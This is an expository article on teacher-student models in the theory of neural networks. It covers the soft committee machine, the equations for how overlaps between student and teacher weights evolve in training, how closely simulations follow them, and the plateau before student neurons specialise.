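# Teacher-student models for studying what neural networks learn

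## What a teacher-student model is

A teacher-student model is an experiment, done mathematically or on a computer, in which one neural network, the student, trains on examples labelled by another, the teacher. The experimenter chooses the teacher and fixes its parameters, and therefore knows the rule behind the labels. This makes it possible to calculate how far the student is from that rule at any point in training, and to compare the internal workings of the two networks. Physicists developed the setup in the late 1980s to study how well a network can learn a rule from examples. Researchers now also use it to find out whether a network that gives the right outputs computes them in the expected way.

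### Networks, training, features and circuits

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The networks in most teacher-student work have two layers of weights. The input is a list of $N$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A hidden layer, which is a row of units called neurons, sits between the input and the output. Each hidden neuron has a weight vector $w$, with one weight for each input number. The neuron multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product $w \cdot x$, is large when the input points in the same direction as the weight vector, so one can think of the weight vector as the direction the neuron responds to.

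The neuron then passes the sum through an activation function $g$, a fixed curve. Two common choices are the ReLU, $g(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative sums with zero, and the error function, $g(z) = \mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt{2})$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at $-1$ and $1$. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs. If $g$ were a straight line through zero, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum of the inputs, however many neurons it had.

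Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures the network's error, here as half the squared difference between the output and the label. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. This procedure doesn't specify what any particular hidden neuron should compute.

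Interpretability researchers try to work out what the neurons in a trained network compute. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that these researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description, though many work with similar informal assumptions. They call a variable in the network's internal computation a feature, and the network encodes it in its activations (the numbers its neurons produce). A circuit combines features into further features from one layer to the next. For example, an image classifier might have a feature for wheels, another for windows, and a circuit that combines them into a feature for cars. Together, the circuits make up the network's mechanism, the internal computation that produces its outputs.

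### The four parts of the setup

An experimenter has to specify an input distribution, a teacher, a student and a training rule. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version general enough to serve as the standard case.

**Input distribution.** Each of the $N$ input numbers is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The inputs are pure noise, so everything there is to learn comes from the teacher.

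**Teacher.** The teacher has $M$ hidden neurons with weight vectors $w^*_1, \dots, w^*_M$ and output weights $v^*_1, \dots, v^*_M$. Its label for the input $x$ is

$$y = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v^*_m \, g\!\left(\frac{w^*_m \cdot x}{\sqrt{N}}\right) + \sigma \zeta .$$

The stars mark the teacher's weights, which never change. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ keeps the sums moderate when the input is long. The last term is optional random noise of strength $\sigma$. Two interpretability terms have exact meanings in such a teacher. The features are the $M$ numbers that the hidden neurons compute, and the circuit is the weighted sum that combines them into the output.

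**Student.** The student has the same form, with $K$ hidden neurons and weights of its own:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \, g\!\left(\frac{w_k \cdot x}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

**Training rule.** For each new example, write $\Delta = \hat{y} - y$ for the student's error and $\lambda_k = w_k \cdot x / \sqrt{N}$ for the sum that reaches hidden neuron $k$. Gradient descent then changes the weights as follows, where $g'$ is the slope of the activation function:

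$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{N}} \, \Delta \, v_k \, g'(\lambda_k) \, x, \qquad v_k \leftarrow v_k - \frac{\eta}{N} \, \Delta \, g(\lambda_k).$$

Each update moves every hidden weight vector along the line of the current input. The vector moves further when the error is large, when the neuron has a large output weight, and when its activation function is steep at the current sum. Goldt and colleagues allow a separate learning rate for each layer and use every example only once, which is called online learning. The update rule uses the teacher's label $y$ but not its weights, so any resemblance that develops between the student's neurons and the teacher's must come through the labels.

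The usual measure of success is the generalisation error, which compares the student with the noiseless teacher on fresh inputs:

$$\epsilon_g = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\langle \left( \hat{y}(x) - f^*(x) \right)^2 \right\rangle .$$

Here $f^*$ is the teacher's output without the noise, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all possible inputs.

Most of the theory still uses a simpler, earlier version. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla fixed every output weight at one, left out the noise and used the error function for $g$. Physicists call this network a soft committee machine. Training changes only the hidden weight vectors, and a few overlaps between those vectors are enough to calculate the error exactly.

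### Realisable tasks and checkable answers

A task is realisable when some choice of weights lets the student represent the teacher's function exactly. A student may fall short of its teacher because the task is unrealisable, or because training did not find the right weights even though they exist. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) studied both realisable and unrealisable tasks in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*.

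When the teacher and student share an activation function, the number of neurons in each usually determines whether the student can match the teacher exactly. A student with as many neurons as the teacher ($K = M$) can copy each one. A larger student can do the same and set its spare output weights to zero, while a smaller one will generally be left with some error. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla use "realizable" only for equal numbers and call the larger student's task "over-realizable", but the wider use of "realizable" covers both cases because zero error is attainable in both. Linear neurons are an exception to the counting rule. A sum of them is itself linear, so a single-neuron student can match a large linear teacher. When the activation functions differ, adding neurons may not be enough for an exact match. A student made of S-shaped neurons can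 approximate a ReLU teacher ever more closely as it grows, but it can't match it exactly at any finite size because a finite sum of smooth curves has no corner.

With a fixed teacher, researchers can calculate the correct output for any input. The lowest possible generalisation error in a realisable task is zero, and the teacher's neurons provide one correct set of internal steps. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) notes that in practical applications, researchers have only a sample of data, and it is unclear whether any formal rule connects the inputs to the outputs. For example, researchers with photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" can measure a network's accuracy on photographs held back from training, but they cannot state the correct output for every possible array of pixels. They also do not know the lowest error that any network could reach or which internal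 steps a correct network should contain.

The teacher-student scenario also applies outside neural networks. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) defines it for any problem of recovering hidden quantities from data, and one of its examples is a falling object. The teacher picks a value for the acceleration of gravity, computes the object's height at a series of known times, and adds measurement noise. The student has to estimate the value from the noisy heights. Zdeborová and Krzakala distinguish two questions about such a problem: whether the data contain enough information to recover the answer, and whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. A researcher who knows the true value, or "ground truth", can study the two questions separately, and so tell a shortage of data from a failure of the algorithm.

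Their student is often given the probability distributions from which the teacher drew the hidden quantities and the noise, information that a network trained by gradient descent lacks. Zdeborová and Krzakala also acknowledge that the approach excludes problems in which nobody has any idea what system produced the data, and much of ordinary machine learning is like this.

### Function, weights and mechanism

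In a teacher-student experiment, "knowing the answer" can mean knowing the target function, which gives the correct output for every input, or knowing the teacher's weights, which are one way of computing that function. The experimenter knows both, but neither determines the student's mechanism, which is the computation the student carries out once trained.

A student can match its teacher's outputs without matching its neurons. Suppose both networks have two inputs and the straight-line activation $g(z) = z$, ignoring the scaling by $\sqrt{N}$. One of the teacher's hidden neurons computes $x_1$, the other computes $x_2$, and the output is their sum. If both of the student's hidden neurons compute $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and its output is also their sum, the two networks agree on every input and the generalisation error is zero, yet neither student neuron corresponds to a teacher neuron. Straight-line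 neurons are an extreme case, because infinitely many pairs of them have the right sum. Curved activation functions rule out many of these alternatives, and under some conditions they leave only harmless changes, such as reordering the neurons. Mathematicians use the term identifiability when the outputs determine the weights up to such changes, and it has to be proved for each type of network.

Students with the same architecture and the same teacher can also reach different internal solutions, depending on how they are trained. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a student with 200 ReLU neurons learns from a teacher with three, on two-dimensional inputs. Two runs differ only in a number that multiplies the student's output. When the multiplier is 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow a lot and gather around the directions of the teacher's neurons. When it is 30, the weight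 vectors hardly move from their random starting points, although the loss still falls. Theorists call the first behaviour rich training and the second lazy training. The falling loss in both runs doesn't show that the two students agree exactly on every input, but a researcher who watched only the loss couldn't tell that just one of them had picked out the teacher's directions.

Goldt and colleagues found a related contrast when they used the same algorithm to train students with five hidden neurons on teachers with two. With S-shaped activation functions, the students showed clear signs of specialisation, meaning that individual student neurons aligned with individual teacher neurons. With ReLUs, every student neuron ended up partly aligned with the teacher's neurons. Because the teacher's activation function changed along with the student's, the students were learning two different targets,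 so the result does not show that one task can have two solutions. It does show that someone who knows the teacher completely, and knows which algorithm trained the student, still can't reliably predict how the student is organised inside.

Researchers therefore have to inspect the student to find out what it learned. If the student is small, comparing its weight vectors with the teacher's may be enough. Larger networks require interpretability tools, and researchers can't validate the results on ordinary models because, as *InterpBench* (2024) observes, the true circuits of the models of interest are unknown. They can instead test the tools on a network whose mechanism is known.

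### Origins and revival

The setup comes from statistical physics, which describes large collections of interacting parts through a few bulk quantities. Zdeborová and Krzakala trace it to Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's "model B", published in 1989. The network was a perceptron, a single neuron that outputs $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Zdeborová explained in a talk that Gardner and Derrida were mainly interested in storage capacity, which is how many patterns with random labels a perceptron can fit. Random labels follow no rule, so a perceptron can memorise them but has nothing to generalise. In model B, a second perceptron with its own weights generates the labels, and the task is to recover those weights.

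Credit for the teacher-student model belongs to several groups. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) also moved from random rules to a deterministic rule defined by a reference perceptron, with noise in the examples. In lecture slides on the model's history, Krzakala lists a 1987 paper by Carnevali and Patarnello and a 1989 paper by Tishby, Levin and Solla alongside Gardner and Derrida's.

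According to *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021), physicists in the early 1990s calculated how a perceptron's error falls as the number of examples grows, and found abrupt transitions. They then studied networks with a hidden layer, and by 1995 they were analysing gradient descent on a stream of fresh examples. Machine-learning researchers took little notice, which the paper attributes mainly to the calculations' lack of mathematical rigour. Enthusiasm for AI was also fading, and by the end of the decade the physicists had largely stopped this work.

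The success of deep learning revived interest in teacher-student models. Modern networks do well on new data even though they can have up to a hundred times as many adjustable parameters as training examples, and classical statistical theory suggests that such networks should do badly. Goldt and colleagues turned to teacher-student models because these give the typical error for data of a specified kind, whereas classical theory aims for worst-case guarantees that hold for any data. The models also make it easy to measure a network's excess size by comparing the number of student neurons, $K$, with the number of teacher neurons, $M$. Goldt and colleagues also proved that the equations physicists had derived in the 1990s become exact as the input grows long, which answers the old complaint about rigour for this class of networks.

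Interpretability has since become another reason to study teacher-student models. Simon and colleagues argue that a mathematical theory of training could explain how mechanisms form in a network and establish when the working assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in a network's activations. They count teacher-student models among the few solvable cases in which a network is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights.

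### Knowledge distillation

Engineers also use "teacher" and "student" in a different sense, for knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) traces the method to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015. The large network was itself trained on natural data, so nobody chose its weights or can fully describe what it computes. The aim is to produce a model that takes less computation to run or, sometimes, performs better than its teacher. The 2025 work on subliminal learning belongs to this tradition. According to *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), its central result is that a teacher can pass a behavioural trait to a student through semantically unrelated training data if the two networks started from the same weights.

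The gap between outputs and mechanism is harder to study in distillation because the mechanisms of both the teacher and the student are unknown. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues partly addressed this by planting known cues in the data. They joined photographs of objects to pictures of clothing and scrambled a small box of pixels whose position could reveal the label. They then removed cues at test time to see which ones a network relied on. This is a looser sense of "mechanism", covering what the output depends on but not how the network computes it. In some runs, the student learned to use the clothing even though the teacher's training data had contained no clothing cue. The teacher could label the images correctly from the box, and the student learned to associate those labels with the clothing.

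*Circuit Distillation* describes a training method meant to pass on the teacher's mechanism. Ordinary distillation matches only the outputs, but this method aligns selected circuits in a student language model of one billion parameters with their counterparts in a teacher of eight billion. The researchers first had to find the teacher's circuits by experiment, whereas in a teacher-student model of the kind that Saad and Solla studied, the teacher's mechanism is specified in advance.

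## How training reduces to a few exact equations

A student with 784 inputs and four hidden neurons has 3,136 hidden weights, and every training example changes nearly all of them. For the soft committee machine, Saad and Solla replaced these weights with a much smaller set of numbers, the overlaps among the student's and teacher's weight vectors. If the teacher also has four neurons, only 26 distinct overlaps change during training. As the number of inputs grows large, these overlaps follow differential equations that a computer can solve without training a network. Biehl and Schwarze (1995) had introduced the approach in *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, starting with a single-neuron network.

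### From inputs to overlaps

As before, $\lambda_k = w_k \cdot x/\sqrt{N}$ is the sum that reaches student neuron $k$. Similarly, $\rho_m = w^*_m \cdot x/\sqrt{N}$ is the sum that reaches teacher neuron $m$. With every output weight fixed at one, the student's output is $\sum_k g(\lambda_k)$ and the teacher's is $\sum_m g(\rho_m)$, where $g(x) = \mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt{2})$. The input affects the two outputs only through these $K + M$ sums, so averaging the error over all inputs requires only the joint distribution of the sums, not the distribution of all $N$ components of $x$.

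That distribution is easy to find. The inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian. Any combination of the sums, such as $2\lambda_1 - \rho_3$, is again a weighted sum of the same inputs, so it is Gaussian too. This makes the sums jointly Gaussian, and their means and covariances then fix the whole distribution. The means are zero. The covariance of two student sums is

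$$\langle \lambda_i \lambda_k \rangle = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{a,b} w_{ia} w_{kb} \langle x_a x_b \rangle = \frac{w_i \cdot w_k}{N},$$

because $\langle x_a x_b \rangle$ is one when $a = b$ and zero otherwise. The same calculation for the other pairs gives three tables of overlaps:

$$Q_{ik} = \frac{w_i \cdot w_k}{N}, \qquad R_{in} = \frac{w_i \cdot w^*_n}{N}, \qquad T_{nm} = \frac{w^*_n \cdot w^*_m}{N}.$$

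The letters $i, j, k$ label student neurons, and $n, m$ label teacher neurons. $R_{in}$ measures how far student neuron $i$ points along teacher neuron $n$. $Q_{ii}$ is the squared length of student neuron $i$'s weight vector, divided by $N$, and $Q_{ik}$ measures how much two student neurons duplicate each other. $T$ describes the teacher and never changes. When $Q_{ii}$ and $T_{nn}$ both equal one, $R_{in}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors.

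### The error in terms of overlaps

Expanding the square in the generalisation error leaves averages of products of two neurons' outputs. Write $I_2(a,b)$ for the average of $g(a)\,g(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are any two of the sums. Then

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k} I_2(i,k) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{n,m} I_2(n,m) - \sum_{i,n} I_2(i,n).$$

For the error function, this average has a closed form:

$$I_2(a,b) = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin \frac{C_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1 + C_{aa})(1 + C_{bb})}}.$$

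Here $C_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two sums, so it is an entry of $Q$, $R$ or $T$, depending on which networks the neurons belong to.

The formula for $I_2(a,b)$ follows from writing erf as an average sign. If $\xi$ is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one, the average sign of $z + \xi$ (counting $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative) is exactly $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt{2})$. So $I_2(a,b)$ is the average product of the signs of $a + \xi_1$ and $b + \xi_2$. The added noise raises the variances to $1 + C_{aa}$ and $1 + C_{bb}$ but leaves the covariance at $C_{ab}$. By a classical result, two Gaussian numbers with mean zero and correlation $r$ have an average sign product of $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$.

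The ones under the square root depend on the factor $\sqrt{2}$ in the definition of $g$. With $g(x) = \mathrm{erf}(x)$, every covariance in the formula would double. Other activation functions lead to other formulas. For ReLU neurons whose sums have variance one, Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, use

$$I_2 = \frac{C}{4} + \frac{\sqrt{1 - C^2}}{2\pi} + \frac{C \arcsin C}{2\pi},$$

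where $C$ is the covariance of the two sums.

### One student neuron and one teacher neuron

With a single neuron in each network, $Q$, $R$ and $T$ are three plain numbers. Suppose both weight vectors have the standard length, so that $Q = T = 1$. The student-student and teacher-teacher terms each contribute $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}$, and the error becomes

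$$\epsilon_g = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{R}{2}.$$

| Overlap $R$ | Angle between weight vectors | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.172 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 |

The first row is easy to check without the formula. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt{2})$ is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and $1$, so its variance is $1/3$. At $R = 0$ the two outputs are independent, so their squared difference averages $2/3$, and half of that is $1/3$.

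### Equations of motion

The error formula applies to any student at any moment. To predict a whole training run, one also needs to know how the overlaps change. In a committee machine, the update for one example is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{N}}\, \Delta\, g'(\lambda_i)\, x .$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with the teacher vector $w^*_n$ and dividing by $N$ turns this into an update for $R$:

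$$R_{in} \leftarrow R_{in} - \frac{\eta}{N}\, \Delta\, g'(\lambda_i)\, \rho_n .$$

The update for $Q_{ik}$ takes more care, because both of its weight vectors move at once. Multiplying out the new vectors gives

$$Q_{ik} \leftarrow Q_{ik} - \frac{\eta}{N}\, \Delta \left[ g'(\lambda_i) \lambda_k + g'(\lambda_k) \lambda_i \right] + \frac{\eta^2}{N}\, \Delta^2 g'(\lambda_i)\, g'(\lambda_k)\, \frac{x \cdot x}{N}.$$

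The last term is the product of the two steps. It is of the same order in $1/N$ as the other terms because both steps lie along the same input $x$, whose squared length is about $N$. Without this shared direction, the product of two such small steps would normally be negligible. Most of each step points in directions unrelated to the teacher, so it barely affects $R$ but lengthens the student's weight vectors.

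Now let $N$ grow without limit. The ratio $x \cdot x/N$ is the average of $N$ squared inputs, so it settles at one. Each example changes the overlaps by an amount of order $1/N$, so it makes sense to measure time as $\alpha = \mu/N$, the number of examples seen so far, $\mu$, divided by the number of inputs. In a short interval $d\alpha$, the student sees $N\,d\alpha$ examples while its overlaps hardly move. The average changes add up to something proportional to $d\alpha$, whereas the random deviations largely cancel and leave a remainder of order $\sqrt{d\alpha/N}$, which vanishes in the limit. Averages can then replace the individual updates:

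$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha} = -\eta \left\langle \Delta\, g'(\lambda_i)\, \rho_n \right\rangle,$$

$$\frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha} = -\eta \left\langle \Delta\, g'(\lambda_i)\, \lambda_k \right\rangle - \eta \left\langle \Delta\, g'(\lambda_k)\, \lambda_i \right\rangle + \eta^2 \left\langle \Delta^2 g'(\lambda_i)\, g'(\lambda_k) \right\rangle .$$

Everything inside the angle brackets is a function of the sums $\lambda$ and $\rho$, whose distribution depends only on the overlaps $Q$, $R$ and $T$. The right-hand sides therefore depend only on the overlaps. Such a system is called closed, meaning that the current overlaps determine how the overlaps will change, without further reference to the weights.

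With the error function, the averages also have explicit formulas. Substituting $\Delta = \sum_j g(\lambda_j) - \sum_m g(\rho_m)$ into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha} = \eta \left[ \sum_{m} I_3(i,n,m) - \sum_{j} I_3(i,n,j) \right],$$

where $I_3(a,b,c)$ is the average of $g'(a)\, b\, g(c)$:

$$I_3(a,b,c) = \frac{2}{\pi}\, \frac{C_{bc}(1 + C_{aa}) - C_{ab} C_{ac}}{(1 + C_{aa}) \sqrt{(1 + C_{aa})(1 + C_{cc}) - C_{ac}^2}} .$$

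The first sum is the contribution of the teacher's output, and the second subtracts what the student's neurons already produce. The terms of order $\eta$ in the equation for $Q$ also use $I_3$. The term of order $\eta^2$ contains the average of a product of four factors. Saad and Solla give a longer formula for this average, which also includes an arcsine.

For one neuron in each network, the equations are short enough to follow by hand. When $Q = T = 1$, the overlap changes at the rate

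$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha} = \frac{\eta}{\pi} \left[ \frac{2 - R^2}{\sqrt{4 - R^2}} - \frac{R}{\sqrt{3}} \right].$$

At $R = 0$ the rate is $\eta/\pi$, or about $0.32\eta$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and 1,000 inputs, the first 1,000 examples raise $R$ from zero to about 0.03. The rate falls to about $0.20\eta$ at $R = 0.5$ and to zero at $R = 1$, where the student's weights match the teacher's.

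However, $Q$ doesn't stay at 1 during training. When $R = 0$ and the learning rate is small enough to ignore the $\eta^2$ term, $Q$ initially falls at a rate of about $0.37\eta$. A student whose neuron points in the wrong direction can reduce its error by producing smaller outputs, so its weight vector shrinks at first and has to grow back as the direction improves. The error table above therefore lists errors for separate states, not successive stages of one training run.

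The $\eta^2$ term matters when the learning rate is large. For a noiseless teacher with $M$ uncorrelated neurons of standard length and a student of the same size, convergence to the perfect solution is guaranteed only below

$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{M + 3/\sqrt{5} - 1},$$

a limit that Goldt and colleagues recovered by a separate calculation. It is about 4.1 for one neuron and 1.25 for four.

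### Trainable output weights and noisy labels

Goldt and colleagues used the same method for networks that also train their output weights. Each output weight $v_i$ joins the overlaps as one more number to track, so a student with four neurons and a teacher with four need 30 changing numbers instead of 26. The equation for $R$ becomes

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha} = \eta_w v_i \left[ \sum_m v^*_m I_3(i,n,m) - \sum_j v_j I_3(i,n,j) \right],$$

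and the output weights follow

$$\frac{dv_i}{d\alpha} = \eta_v \left[ \sum_n v^*_n I_2(i,n) - \sum_j v_j I_2(i,j) \right].$$

Here $\eta_w$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates of the two layers. The update rule divides the output layer's step by $N$ so that the output weights and the overlaps change on the same timescale. A neuron's output weight stops changing when the neuron's output is as strongly correlated with the student's output as with the teacher's. In the error formula, each $I_2$ is now multiplied by the output weights of its two neurons.

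Label noise has mean zero and is independent of the input, so it drops out of the average changes in $R$ and $v$. The equation for $Q$ contains the squared error, so there the noise adds $\eta_w^2 \sigma^2 v_i v_k \langle g'(\lambda_i)\, g'(\lambda_k) \rangle$. Noisy labels therefore first affect the overlaps by lengthening the student's weight vectors, in proportion to the square of the learning rate.

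### How closely real training follows the equations

The equations assume an infinitely long input, but a real network's input has a finite length $N$. Goldt and colleagues proved that over any fixed stretch of rescaled time, from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = \mathcal{T}$, the expected distance between the overlaps of an actual training run and the solution of the equations is at most $C(\mathcal{T})/\sqrt{N}$. The constant $C(\mathcal{T})$ depends on the length of the stretch but not on $N$, so quadrupling $N$ halves the bound.

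The main steps of the proof show that the average change per example matches the differential equations up to an error of order $N^{-3/2}$, and that the random part of each change has a variance of order $N^{-2}$. A run contains $N\mathcal{T}$ examples, so the variances add up to order $1/N$, giving a typical deviation of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem assumes that the activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded. The error function meets this condition, but ReLUs and linear neurons don't. The condition isn't always necessary in practice, since Goldt and colleagues' predictions of the final error of linear students also matched their simulations.

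The theorem doesn't give the value of the constant, so only simulations can show how large $N$ has to be for the equations to be accurate. Goldt and colleagues compared the equations with single training runs for networks with 784 inputs and a teacher with four neurons. The predicted and simulated error curves agreed very well for students of several sizes. A single run is a fair test because the theory predicts that random differences between runs with the same initial overlaps disappear as $N$ grows.

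*A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) rederived the equations and repeated the comparison with new code. The networks again had 784 inputs and four teacher neurons, and the number of student neurons varied. The predicted and simulated errors agreed both for committee machines and for students with trainable output weights. For the latter, the alignments between the measured and predicted values of $Q$, $R$ and $v$, computed with a dot product, also stayed close to one, apart from small drops where the loss was falling most steeply. Finite networks fluctuate most at these points, and a slight difference in timing there also produces a visible difference in the overlaps.

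Students that start from different random weights can follow visibly different error curves, especially when the initial weights are large. The equations allow for these differences because they start from each student's initial overlaps. The primer reports that the equations tracked each curve.

Replication is also useful because the formulas are long and published versions contain small errors. For example, Goldt and colleagues' supplement gives the prefactor of $I_2$ as $1/\pi$ in one place, which would make the average squared output of a standard neuron $1/6$ instead of the correct $1/3$. The primer's equation for $Q$ is correct for one example per update but omits a factor for larger batches. If each update averages the gradient over $B$ fresh examples, the $\eta^2$ term should shrink by a factor of $B$, because different inputs are nearly perpendicular and their random contributions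 partly cancel. Goldt and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels are consistent with this: larger batches lowered the final error, up to a batch size beyond which increases had little further effect.

### What each assumption provides

Gaussian inputs make the sums $\lambda$ and $\rho$ exactly jointly Gaussian, even when $N$ is small. Independent inputs with another distribution, such as random values of $+1$ and $-1$, work almost as well in a large network, because a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian. If the inputs are correlated, so that $\langle x_a x_b \rangle$ isn't zero for different inputs, an earlier step in the derivation fails. The covariance of two sums is no longer the plain dot product of their weight vectors, so $Q$, $R$ and $T$ don't contain enough information to calculate the error.

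A large number of inputs makes the equations deterministic. With few inputs, the formula for the error still holds because it depends only on the Gaussian distribution of the sums, but the derivation can no longer replace $x \cdot x/N$ with one and individual updates with their averages. With 784 inputs, $x \cdot x/N$ typically differs from one by about 5% on a single example, and these differences largely cancel over thousands of examples. With ten inputs, the typical difference is about 45%, and the overlaps follow a random path that no deterministic equation can predict.

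The hidden layers have to be small because the number of overlaps grows with the square of their size. Suppose the student and the teacher each have 784 neurons and 784 inputs. The student then has 614,656 hidden weights but about 922,000 distinct overlaps with itself and the teacher, so the equations would be harder to solve than the original training problem. Random overlaps of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which are negligible when there are only a few, can also add up to a sizeable effect when there are hundreds of thousands. The theorem no longer applies in this case because it requires the numbers of neurons to stay fixed as $N$ grows.

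Afanah and Rosenow reduced the many overlaps to three averages. Their theory describes students in statistical equilibrium on a set of training examples, not online learning. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, returned to online learning and let the hidden layers grow in proportion to the number of inputs. They tracked the distribution of the overlaps rather than each overlap separately. Early in training, the overlaps between student and teacher neurons form a bell curve, so its mean and width are enough to describe them. Equations for a few summary quantities closely matched simulations of networks with 400 hidden neurons and 100 inputs.

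This approximation assumes that the overlaps follow a bell curve, and it usually fails partway through training. When student neurons begin to align with particular teacher neurons, a few overlaps grow far larger than the rest and the distribution is no longer a bell curve. Zhou and colleagues could estimate when this happens, but they found no small closed set of equations for what follows. The simple theory for wide networks therefore covers only the period before this alignment, while the Saad and Solla equations cover all of training but apply only to narrow networks.

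### Fresh and reused examples

The calculation of the covariances averages over the input while holding the weights fixed. This is valid only if the weights are independent of the current example, which using a fresh example at every step guarantees. Using fresh examples also means that each update follows, on average, the slope of the error over all possible inputs, as *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) explains. Training on a fixed data set instead follows the slope of the error on that set.

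To see how reuse breaks the derivation, suppose a student trains on the same example twice in a row. The first update adds a multiple of $x$ to each weight vector. When $x$ returns, the sum that reaches neuron $i$ of a committee machine has changed from $\lambda_i$ to

$$\lambda_i - \eta\, \Delta\, g'(\lambda_i)\, \frac{x \cdot x}{N} \approx \lambda_i - \eta\, \Delta\, g'(\lambda_i).$$

The shift doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. With a longer input, each weight changes less, but more weights change in the direction of this example. The neuron's sum now depends on the error the student made on the example the first time, and that error can't be recovered from the overlaps. Two students with identical overlaps can therefore respond differently to an old example, although they would behave alike, on average, on new ones.

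In Goldt and colleagues' simulations, large but finite training sets gave qualitatively the same results as online learning, while small ones did not. Sollich and Barber developed an early theory of the finite case in *On-line Learning from Finite Training Sets in Nonlinear Networks*, deriving equations for soft committee machines. These equations are exact only for linear networks or infinitely large training sets.

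More recent work uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that tracks the history the overlaps leave out. Its equations involve the correlations between a network's states at different times and the network's response at one time to an earlier change. These are functions of two times, which are much harder to compute than a list of current overlaps. Physicists used heuristic arguments to derive such equations for shallow networks in 2020, and *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) develops a framework that covers shallow networks trained with repeated passes over the data.

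Reusing examples can also help a student learn. For some targets with a single hidden direction, the average update does not initially move the student towards the teacher, and online learning leaves the overlap at zero for any number of examples proportional to $N$. According to *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026), repeated passes over a data set of that size can produce a non-zero overlap for many of these targets. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using the same batch twice can be enough.

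Zhou and colleagues argue that online learning is a reasonable model of how companies train large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or twice, but they consider it only an approximation for image classifiers. The difference between once and twice may matter more than this suggests, because repeating a batch even once can affect what small two-layer networks learn. It is unclear how much of this effect remains when a large model is trained on a text again after a lot of other text.

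## When student neurons come to match teacher neurons

The equations in the previous section track the overlaps between student and teacher neurons, so they describe a student's internal organisation as well as its error. When Saad and Solla solved them for a student and a teacher with three neurons each, the error fell quickly and then hardly changed for a long time. During this plateau, every student neuron was equally aligned with every teacher neuron. The error fell again only when the student neurons specialised, each becoming more aligned with a different teacher neuron. Goldt and colleagues observed the same sequence in a simulated training run.

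### Two student neurons and two teacher neurons

The smallest example of this plateau has two neurons in each network. Let the teacher's weight vectors be perpendicular and of standard length, so that $T_{11} = T_{22} = 1$ and $T_{12} = 0$, and let the learning rate be small enough to ignore the $\eta^2$ terms. A student whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every input, so its error is half the variance of the teacher's output, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}$.

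Training from small random weights first brings both student vectors close to the same mixture of the teacher's vectors, $w_1 = w_2 = c\,(w^*_1 + w^*_2)$. Every entry of $R$ is then $c$ and every entry of $Q$ is $2c^2$, and the error formula becomes

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{4}{\pi} \arcsin \frac{2c^2}{1 + 2c^2} - \frac{8}{\pi} \arcsin \frac{c}{\sqrt{2(1 + 2c^2)}} .$$

This is lowest at $c = 1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41, where every entry of $Q$ is $1/3$. Both arcsines then have the argument $1/4$, so

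$$\epsilon_g = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{4}{\pi} \arcsin \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.012 .$$

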